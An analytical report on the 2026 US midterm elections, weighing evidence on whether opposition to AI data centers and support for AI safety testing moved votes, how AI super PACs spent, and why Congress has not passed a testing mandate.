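Whichever count is right, these votes are better evidence of opposition than a poll is, because they had consequences. But they took place only where someone had put the question on the ballot, often because of a particular project. The 260,000 votes equal only about 6% of those cast for the two main candidates in Ohio's Senate race. The results show how people vote when a data center might come to their town, a possibility most Americans have never had to consider.

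They also don't show that data centers affected which candidates people chose. A Republican in Wilmington could reject the rezonings and vote for every Republican on the same ballot. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the webinar that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the places that restricted data centers. The measures may have been so popular partly because people could support them without abandoning their party.

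The one defeat for the restricting side was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of voters rejected a requirement for an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. This sounds a little like a testing mandate, which would also require a check before something goes ahead. But only 430 people voted, and the measure did not mention data centers. Some voters may have seen it as an obstacle to other kinds of business, and opponents of data centers may have thought it too weak.

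Harwood was part of a pattern, however. Lundry found that restrictions did best when voters could picture what they were voting against:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Complete bans | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
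| Rules about process that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

Without Harwood, the average for the process rules was still only 57%. This is a mild warning for supporters of a testing mandate, which is also a process rule. But with just five such measures, the average could easily reflect local circumstances. The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required very large data centers to post a bond before they could get a tax break, instead of banning them, and it passed with 87%. Voters may readily accept a procedure when the ballot states its purpose.

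### The case for a "data center election"

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, with 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats. In *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, Aronoff (2026) calls this the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century and sees a surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd district as a sign of the role data centers played. *Reason* went further and called it "the data center election after all", citing the ballot measures and the majority who called data centers a crucial or major factor.

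Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from "AI Skeptic" to "AI Booster" and reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost so far were boosters. It concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose, but the 13 losses support this only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect 12 of any 15 to be boosters, so 13 would be unremarkable.

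The Senate figures are weaker still, since only two of the five defeated Republican senators had booster scores. Newsweek gives the share as 60%, apparently by adding Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who had received a lot of money from the industry. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline", but the ads also portrayed Graham as a puppet of President Trump who cared little about the cost of living. A voter persuaded by them might therefore not have been voting on data centers.

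The Ohio Senate race is probably the best example for those who think data centers mattered. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and former senator, ran ads calling the Republican Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Another ad accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Lundry cites an August memo in which the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers an anchor around Husted's neck. Husted sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need, but it failed to pass. Brown won 50% to 45%.

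Both campaigns evidently thought the issue could move votes in Ohio, and they had more at stake than most commentators. But Brown's five-point win was the narrowest of the four Democratic Senate victories featured on ABC News's results page. Democrats won by 8 points in Maine, 12 in Texas and 18 in Georgia. The states differ too much for these margins to show that the data center ads failed, but Ohio's result doesn't look unusual enough to need a special explanation.

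In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new data center approvals and beat Governor Greg Abbott. The issue mattered to Texans because of their electric bills, which 76% of voters in a University of Houston poll expected a new local data center to raise. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line stances also ended long Republican control of the governorships in Ohio and Georgia.

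However, Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser who worked on campaigns in Texas, said that Abbott had become more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, so voters there were not simply choosing between a supporter and an opponent. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who won another term, had also become more skeptical. If both candidates in a race move toward the popular side, the winner's position doesn't explain much about the result.

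### What voters thought of the parties

Another argument is that voters came to trust Democrats more on data centers during the campaign. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a post-election survey by Hart Research for Climate Power, a climate advocacy group. Voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points, while the group says neither party had an advantage in August. Voters also agreed by 56% to 20% that Trump and the Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people.

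Climate Power had an interest in this result. Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) describes it as a group that backs Democrats and reports that in August it was advising the party to use the issue, so it would welcome a poll showing that its advice had worked. The statement about putting data centers ahead of the American people is also loaded, because people who disliked Trump could agree with it for that reason alone.

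The change since August is harder to dismiss. The Democrats' lead on data centers grew from nothing to 21 points, which suggests that many voters learned which party was more critical of them. Voters needed to know this before they could vote on the issue, but the poll doesn't show that they did vote on it. Some people may have decided to vote Democratic because of prices or the war and then said they preferred Democrats on data centers too. Hart could have separated these explanations only by interviewing the same people repeatedly, as Meier and Campbell did in 1972.

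Survey researchers writing for Talking Points Memo suggest that Republicans' connections with an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to the party's losses, a weaker claim than their headline makes. Their August survey found that 65% of adults opposed a local data center, including 52% of Republicans. That opposition could have affected votes, but the survey result shows only people's position on data centers, not whether it changed how they voted.

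### Did the ads work?

Democrats spent heavily on ads that mentioned AI data centers. According to Climate Power's memo, $311 million went to such ads in 137 races across 42 states, with $234 million from Democrats and $71 million from Republicans. Newsweek gives a lower figure of $140 million for anti-data center ads by Democratic campaigns and their allies, perhaps because an ad can mention data centers without being mainly about them.

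*Reason* argues that data centers mattered, but it also reports that Democrats who featured them in their advertising tended to do worse, the opposite of what we might expect if the issue was winning votes. Before the election, campaign operatives from both parties had also told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly.

Reason argues that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them. If so, the ads had little effect even though voters cared about the issue. This explanation fits what happened with Abbott, but not the 21-point advantage in the Hart poll, because voters who saw no difference between the parties should not have preferred one so strongly.

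A simpler explanation is that campaigns buy most of their ads in close races. A Democrat in a safe city district can win by 50 points without mentioning data centers or buying any ads, while one in a difficult district may spend millions and win by two. Comparing the two would make almost any kind of advertising look harmful. A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with the party's earlier results in the same district, and would match candidates who spent similar amounts on ads about different subjects. Without such a test, the poor results of Democrats who ran these ads are weak evidence that the ads failed.

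### Why a national swing hides the effect of one issue

When one party gains almost everywhere, anything its candidates did can look like a cause of their success. Suppose Democrats got 46% of the vote in each of two similar districts at the last election. This time, one of their candidates campaigns against data centers and gets 54%, while the other never mentions them and gets 53%. The first candidate gained eight points, but the second gained seven without mentioning data centers. The one-point difference could come from the campaign against data centers, or from a better candidate or an opponent's scandal.

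Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing many pairs of districts, but they would still miss any effect that was the same everywhere. People across the country heard about data centers in the news, and Trump publicly defended the centers. If Republicans lost a point in every district because of this, comparing districts would not reveal it.

Data centers are also hard to separate from the cost of living as a voting issue. In TrueDot's survey, the most common worry about them was higher electricity bills, at 23%. In the Hart poll, voters blamed them most for making energy prices worse, ahead of oil and gas companies and Trump. A woman who voted Democratic because of her electric bill may never have heard of a data center. But the campaign against data centers may have persuaded her to blame Republicans for the bill. In that case data centers changed her vote, even though she would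 tell a pollster that prices did.

Lundry concludes that this was an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see. This reading seems the most plausible because it explains both the landslides on local measures and AI's low rank among reasons for voting. It doesn't show how many candidates gained votes from the issue.

Data centers probably did not decide who controls the House. Democrats won 41 more seats than the 218 they needed, so data centers would have had to decide at least 42 races. The Senate is less certain, since Democrats won only three more seats than the 51 they needed, and four close races could have changed the outcome.

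### No Election Day question about testing

No Election Day survey seems to have published a result on AI safety or testing. ABC News lists the economy, foreign policy, health care, immigration, crime and education as examples of issues in the Voter Poll, and the AI results that the networks and the AP reported were about data centers. African American Research Collaborative/BSP Research's *2026 Midterm Election Voter Poll* (2026), a separate survey of more than 10,000 voters, highlights concerns about democracy, voting rights and immigration, and none of its main findings are about AI.

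The closest result comes from a TrueDot survey shortly before the election, in which 15% named AI harms as their worry about data centers. Some of them may have been thinking of dangerous models, but others probably meant job losses or fake videos. The whole group was still smaller than the one that worried about electricity bills. Blocking a data center also would not make any company test its models.

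Opposition to data centers also depends heavily on where they are. A Stockton University poll found New Jersey residents evenly split on data centers nationally, with 40% in support and 40% opposed. Opposition rose to 52% for data centers in New Jersey and 65% for ones in their own town. A campaign for AI safety testing can't draw on this local opposition.

Cygnal's poll is somewhat more encouraging for supporters of testing. Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to Buchanan. So voters can want action against AI companies without having voted because of AI. But a crackdown could mean many things besides testing, including higher taxes or a limit on new buildings.

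Voters would also have struggled to choose between the parties on AI safety, where the two parties' averages in Newsweek's ratings were close. On data centers, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, with higher scores meaning more favorable to the industry, so voters could tell which party was more likely to oppose them. A voter who wanted a testing mandate would have had to learn the positions of the individual candidates in her district.

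## How did candidates who campaigned on AI safety rules fare?

Several candidates known for AI safety legislation won seats in Congress in 2026, but the most famous of them, Alex Bores, lost. These races are the most direct evidence available on whether AI safety wins votes, because AI law itself was at issue and not just data centers. The evidence is still weak, because Bores lost to a rival who supported the same law, and the winners were Democrats in a landslide year for their party. No candidate seems to have made a testing mandate the main theme of a campaign.

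### Bores lost to a supporter of his own law

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Both were members of the New York State Assembly, where Bores, a former computer engineer, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

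Bores lost even though most of the AI money in his race supported him. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analyzed campaign filings and found that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, which would put Public First's share closer to $13 million. Even by that estimate, Public First, which supported him, outspent Leading the Future, which opposed him, by about eight to five.

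Voters also had little reason to choose between Bores and Lasher on AI policy. A week before the vote, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Lasher had supported the RAISE Act. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs Public First, told them that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and "We win either way."

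The primary tested only whether voters would prefer a candidate who had led on AI safety to Lasher, who agreed with him. Too few did to overcome Lasher's other advantages. Lasher was a former aide to Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and to Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) reports that both men endorsed him, as did many of the district's influential Democratic clubs. The other candidates included a grandson of President Kennedy and George Conway, a former Republican known for attacking Donald Trump, so Manhattan Democrats could have had strong opinions about the race without considering AI.

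Second place was a decent result in such a field, and the industry's attacks may have helped Bores. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought the ads let him present himself as the victim of "a small group of AI oligarchs." But Public First, which backed Bores, had money from Anthropic, and his rival Jack Schlossberg, the Kennedy grandson, told him he was caught in a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." The spending made Bores famous but also made him look like one company's candidate, and we can't separate these effects on the result from the effect of his views on safety.

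### The candidates who won

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI transparency legislation, won the 11th district in San Francisco, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Public First spent about $3.5 million supporting him. On Election Day, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) also named Abdul El-Sayed and Manny Rutinel among the candidates who could strengthen the AI safety movement in Congress.

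| Candidate | Race | Record or promise on AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Co-wrote the RAISE Act | Lost |
| Micah Lasher | New York's 12th district | Supported the RAISE Act | Won |
| Scott Wiener | California's 11th district | Wrote AI transparency legislation | Won |
| Manny Rutinel | Colorado's 8th district | Sponsored a broad state AI law | Won |
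| Abdul El-Sayed | Michigan Senate | Promised a federal AI agency and a ban on superintelligence | Won |

Wiener's win is weak evidence about AI as a voting issue because he had other strengths. He had represented San Francisco in the state senate for almost ten years and was at least as well known for his housing bills. The district was also certain to elect a Democrat.

Rutinel's race was closer to a real contest, since he unseated a Republican, Gabe Evans. But Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so many candidates with no record on AI did the same. Also, the Colorado law Rutinel sponsored is mainly about discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, not about testing models for dangers.

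El-Sayed is the best example of a candidate who campaigned openly on strict AI rules and won statewide. Curi reports that El-Sayed called AI the most important issue going into Election Day. But he tied it to jobs and affordability, so a voter could have liked his message without caring about dangerous models. Democrats also won Senate races that fall in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina, all much harder states for them than Michigan.

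These results show that a candidate could support strict AI rules and still win. That matters to politicians who fear the industry's money, but the results don't show that supporting the rules won votes.

### Who paid for the campaigns

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The group wants Congress to preempt state AI laws with one national set of rules. According to GZERO Media, it borrowed its methods from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that spent heavily in 2024.

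Carson helped found Public First to oppose it. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, but Sledge notes that the company barred the use of its donations on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a group that can pay for its other work with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million personally.

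Smaller groups joined both sides. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, promoted AI and backed Republicans. Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI workers and teachers' unions, attacked candidates it considered too friendly to the industry, as did the Democratic group Tomorrow Together. You Can Push Back, funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, supported candidates who wanted AI rules.

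Gage puts total spending at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stronger rules. Stan cites a tracker that found $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage's industry figure is probably too low, since Leading the Future had spent about $27 million on primaries alone by late October and, according to Stan, spent about $10 million on the general election. The groups that wanted regulation roughly matched the industry's spending and may have exceeded it, so supporters of AI rules can't easily blame disappointing results on a lack of money.

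Most of the money went to primaries, where the two main networks spent $50.7 million. Just before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to competitive general-election races. Sledge thinks the groups pulled back because the public had soured on AI. Leading the Future may also have been saving money, since it finished with just over $20 million and said it was looking ahead to 2028.

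### The ads mostly avoided AI

The two main networks, Public First and Leading the Future, existed to influence AI policy. Curi reports that they spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races through their affiliated super PACs, but that their television and digital ads "largely avoided" AI. One tech industry super PAC ran ads about Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports immigrants.

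Leading the Future had an obvious reason to advertise on other subjects, because limits on state AI laws are unpopular and an ad praising a candidate for supporting them might have lost votes. Public First's silence is more revealing because its position was popular. If its strategists had thought that promising safety tests would move many voters, they could have advertised that promise almost anywhere. They evidently expected other subjects to help their candidates more, as AI's low rank among voters' concerns would suggest.

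But their choice doesn't prove that ads about safety would have failed. Strategists can be wrong, and they tend to use messages that have worked before. In New York, an ad about AI safety might also have helped Lasher, who agreed with Bores.

An industry could also use a super PAC to gain influence over Congress without making voters care about AI or changing anyone's opinion of it. Suppose a group spends $1 million attacking a congressman over immigration because he supported a testing mandate. If he loses, his former colleagues may conclude that supporting a mandate is politically risky, even though the voters who removed him never heard of it. Bores warned that the spending against him would discourage other lawmakers from regulating AI.

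Some groups did run ads about AI. Guardrails Alliance advertised candidates' positions on it in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California, and Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans' records on it in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. On the other side, Alliance for a Better Future bought an ad in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). The Republican it supported, Senator Roger Marshall, lost, but AI groups had spent only $81,000 to support him, so the ad probably had little to do with his loss.

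Candidates' own ads were also more likely to criticize the AI industry than to propose testing its products. Many Democratic ads, for example, opposed data centers.

### Why win rates prove little

A super PAC can have a high win rate without affecting any race. Suppose it backs 68 candidates, 60 with a 95% chance of winning and eight with a 50% chance. Even if it spent nothing, it should expect 57 wins from the first group and four from the second, a win rate of about 90%.

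*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 of the 2026 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. A newsletter reported Fairshake's overall success rate as 92%.

Counting only competitive races solves that problem, but a group's record then depends on whether primaries count as well as general elections. Gage says that Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, including Laurie Buckhout's in North Carolina. However, White reports that it spent its $509,000 on Buckhout in her primary, which she won, so she could be counted as a success. She lost in November after Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her. Similarly, Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he then lost to a Democrat.

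Spending totals can also be misleading. White found that crypto and AI groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races called by the morning after the election, and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending on the Ohio Senate race, from which we can learn almost nothing about AI groups.

Public First's record is more useful because it backed candidates of both parties. In the general-election races that Gage lists, all four of its Democrats won and four of its five Republicans lost. These candidates presumably held similar views on AI rules, so the difference in their results probably came from the national swing to the Democrats.

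Party affiliation can't explain who wins a primary, but primaries have few voters and local endorsements easily sway them. About 88,000 people voted in the neighboring 10th district's Democratic primary, held the same day as Bores's. If 100,000 people voted in his race, the two AI networks spent more than $200 per voter. No group could spend nearly that much per voter nationwide, so even a clear success in his race would have been hard to repeat.

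In other New York primaries that night, Democrats were divided over Israel and whether older politicians should make way for younger ones, according to NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026). All three House candidates endorsed by New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, won. A local advantage such as a popular mayor's endorsement can easily outweigh a candidate's position on AI.

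### What would be a fair test?

A fair test would compare candidates who disagree about a testing mandate but are otherwise as similar as possible. The best case would be a primary for an open seat in which one candidate promised mandatory testing and the other promised to leave testing to companies. They would need similar endorsements and budgets, and most voters would have to know their positions on testing. Even then, a scandal could decide any one race, so researchers would need many such races.

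Campaigns could get an answer much sooner with an experiment. Public First could have mailed voters in a random half of a district's precincts a leaflet about a candidate's support for safety tests, and mailed voters in the other half a leaflet about the same candidate's plan for lower rents. If the candidate did two points better in the precincts that received the safety leaflet, and the result held up in other districts, testing would be the stronger message. Comparing both groups with a third that received no leaflet would show whether either message gained votes.

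This method would work even in a landslide, because the national swing would affect all the precincts. It would also measure votes rather than what people say about their votes. The AI groups had enough money to run many such experiments, and they may have done so privately, since campaigns often keep this kind of research to themselves.

### Was any incumbent punished?

There is no clear case of a member of Congress losing because of opposition to safety testing, though several lost after groups attacked them over AI in general.

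Gage reports that Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance were "11 for 11" against the candidates they targeted. That count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so ten candidates lost. Nine were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the wider swing against the party.

All six of Tomorrow Together's targets were Republican incumbents, and all six lost, which is not very surprising given how vulnerable they were. To learn whether the group's ads mattered, we would need to know how often similarly vulnerable Republicans lost without them. If 80% did, all six targets would lose about a quarter of the time even if the ads had no effect, and more often if the same national mood affected all six races.

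The most interesting defeat is that of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles whom Leading the Future had endorsed, because a wave against Republicans can't explain it. Guardrails Alliance, which says it aims to make AI money politically toxic, attacked him over his position on AI and can reasonably point to his defeat as a possible success.

But Gomez could have lost for other reasons. Two sitting Democrats in New York had already lost primaries in June to challengers Mamdani had endorsed, which suggests that some Democratic voters were tired of their incumbents. If AI did hurt Gomez, it may have been because voters disliked the industry's support for him, not because they had a view on testing. Voters who distrust a candidate's donors may not know what law those donors are trying to stop.

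Evans, the Republican whom Rutinel unseated, is another possible case. White reports that Public First spent $600,000 opposing him. Since the network mostly kept AI out of its ads, many voters who saw them may not have known that it opposed him because of AI. An incumbent can therefore lose partly because of his position on AI even if voters didn't punish him for it.

### How commentators read the results

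The AI groups interpreted the results in their own favor, as Curi had predicted. Carson said Public First had "showed our might", even though most of the Republicans it featured lost. Leading the Future said that 2028 would show who actually cared. In October, before the results were known, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) blames the industry's poor results on a backlash against AI. Chow makes two claims, neither about safety testing: that anger over data centers helped Democrats win, and that groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn money into victories. There is little good evidence for the claim about data centers, but the claim about money fits Leading the Future's losses in competitive races.

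*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, distinguishes more carefully between AI's part in the campaign, its role in voters' decisions and on the ballot, and the election's effect on policy. Ads can mention AI constantly without changing votes, and a new Congress can treat AI differently even if voters chose its members because of food prices.

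Before the results, Curi asked in Axios whether openly campaigning on AI rules would be a winning strategy and whether the next Congress would have a louder AI safety bloc. The victories of Wiener, Rutinel and El-Sayed make a louder bloc likely, but they don't show that the strategy worked, since all three might have won without mentioning AI. Still, a small group of members who know the subject well could write a testing bill and press for a vote that would force their colleagues to take a public position.

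## Why has Congress not passed a testing mandate?

Congress has not passed a testing mandate mainly because the Republican leaders who controlled its agenda did not want one. The senators who wanted an AI safety law also disagreed about whether it should override state laws and who should run the tests. Weak pressure from voters probably made it easier for leaders to do nothing, but there is little direct evidence of that.

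Neither the full House nor the full Senate seems to have held a recorded vote on a testing mandate by early December 2026. The federal government relies instead on voluntary reviews and on promises from six companies.

### From Biden's order to Trump's voluntary reviews

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government on their training and share the results of their safety tests, but the order did not require them to run tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

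In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a program in the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers, including loss of human control. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, and those that didn't would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill is a testing mandate, but a fairly weak one, because a bad result would not automatically keep a model off the market.

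A year later, the bill had still not had a vote, and its sponsors wrote to congressional leaders to ask for one. They argued, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The White House seemed to be moving toward its own mandate in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett compared testing AI models to approving drugs. But the executive order Trump signed in early June only set up voluntary reviews by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An anonymous blog post, *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), adds that the reviews could take place up to 30 days before a model's release and that the order was mostly about cybersecurity. Drug reviews are mandatory, so the order fell well short of what Hassett's comparison suggested.

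In August the administration met the leading AI companies to clarify how it would handle their most advanced models, but it kept the rules private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The next month a coalition of groups asked the White House to publish its review framework, arguing that Congress needed to see it while working on its own rules (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). Hawley was glad the administration was doing some testing informally, but he wanted a law to ensure it continued.

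### The bills of 2026

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed House proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call reports that it would cover developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, so a small startup could build an equally dangerous model without being covered. These developers would have to publish a framework explaining whether a model posed a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They could owe up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements.

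The draft also required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). But it was closer to a disclosure and audit law than to a testing mandate, because developers would report the thresholds they used to judge whether a risk was catastrophic, and the audits could easily come after a model's release.

In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which kept the audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It was probably among the 11 AI bills that House committees approved that summer. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

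Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would also require testing. The bill would require powerful models to have a shutdown mechanism and allow the Department of Homeland Security to order its use. It does not seem to have had a floor vote either.

The Senate briefly looked more promising. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block the release of models it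 judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court.

That could have become a strong mandate, but the senators had not published a text and were still debating how much power the government should have. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that any committee vote on amending and approving a bill would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and January. The committee does not appear to have held one by early December.

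### The closest thing to a vote

On the day the talks' collapse became public, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a different bill on the Senate floor. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. The board could presumably use that time to test them, which would make the bill close to a testing mandate.

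Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a roll call if no senator objects. Cruz objected, and the bill did not advance. Warner can hardly have expected to succeed, since the bill was so new that it had no number, but his request made one senator oppose it openly.

Voters learned very little about where the other 98 senators stood. Any who privately opposed the bill could stay silent because Cruz had already blocked it, and its supporters had no chance to vote for it. Even if nobody had objected, the bill would have passed without a roll-call vote. Cruz himself does not face reelection until 2030.

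In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws, but that vote was about preemption, so it doesn't show who would vote for federal testing. House committee members may also have cast recorded votes on audits. Voters could check who sponsored which bill, but most members sponsored none of them and can say they support safety without having to prove it.

### What the companies have promised

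On September 29, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

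The accord set no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and said they would aim for an independent board committee to meet by then (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

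None of these deadlines requires a company to test a model before releasing it. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could sign a contract with one on New Year's Eve, release two models in the spring and receive its first audit report in the summer. The controls also seem narrower than the tests most safety advocates want. Their purpose, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Testers look for other dangers too.

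The accord could still do some good. An outside auditor might find a problem that a company's staff had missed or chosen not to mention, and a company that broke a promise made at the White House would be embarrassed. But the accord covers only the six companies that signed it. Amazon is not one of them, although its founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch that day.

The accord also gave Republican leaders something to cite instead of a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's principles that afternoon and did not commit to writing legislation. The accord leaves room for later legislation: "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

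### Trump and the Republican leaders

Trump publicly opposed a mandate. Two weeks before the accord, he called fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). If he had vetoed a mandate, Congress would have needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

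But no bill got far enough for Trump to veto. If his opposition mattered, it did so by discouraging Republicans from bringing one to a vote. Johnson said much the same that week, telling reporters that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. He may have been following the president, or he may have agreed with him.

Presidential opposition also can't explain why Congress passed no testing mandate during the almost 15 months that Biden's order was in force, before Trump returned. Thune and Klobuchar got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee during that Congress, but it never became law.

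The evidence that party leaders and committee chairs stopped the bills is better, because we can see where each one stalled. Eleven House bills were waiting for floor time that only the leadership could easily give them. Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess running past the election, and some Democrats asked him to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). In the Senate, Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

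House members can force a vote without the Speaker's consent if 218 of them sign a petition. Reaching 218 signatures would have required several Republicans to defy Johnson and Trump a few weeks before an election, over an issue that few voters ranked highly.

Leaders' control of the agenda explains how the bills stopped better than it explains why. Leaders sometimes schedule votes they would rather avoid if their members are frightened enough of voters, but Republican senators do not seem to have been that frightened. They held their weekly policy lunch on September 15, during the loudest public argument about AI safety so far, and several said afterwards that the subject had not come up in any depth.

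### Sixty votes in the Senate

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents block a final vote by refusing to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats, so even a mandate that every Republican supported would have needed seven votes from outside the party.

No testing mandate came up for debate, so none was filibustered, but the Senate's 60-vote threshold affected the earlier negotiations. Cruz could probably have gotten a bill through his committee with Republican votes alone, but it would then have failed on the floor, so he needed Klobuchar's support. He said he was frustrated that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill".

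The Senate's 60-vote threshold can't explain why the House didn't pass the FRONTIER Act, which already had sponsors from both parties and needed only a simple majority there. The threshold would be a much more convincing explanation if the House had passed the bill and the Senate had then failed to reach 60 votes.

### The argument over state laws

Republican leaders wanted any federal AI law to override at least some state laws, and many Democrats and safety groups refused to accept that. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on how people use them. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times.

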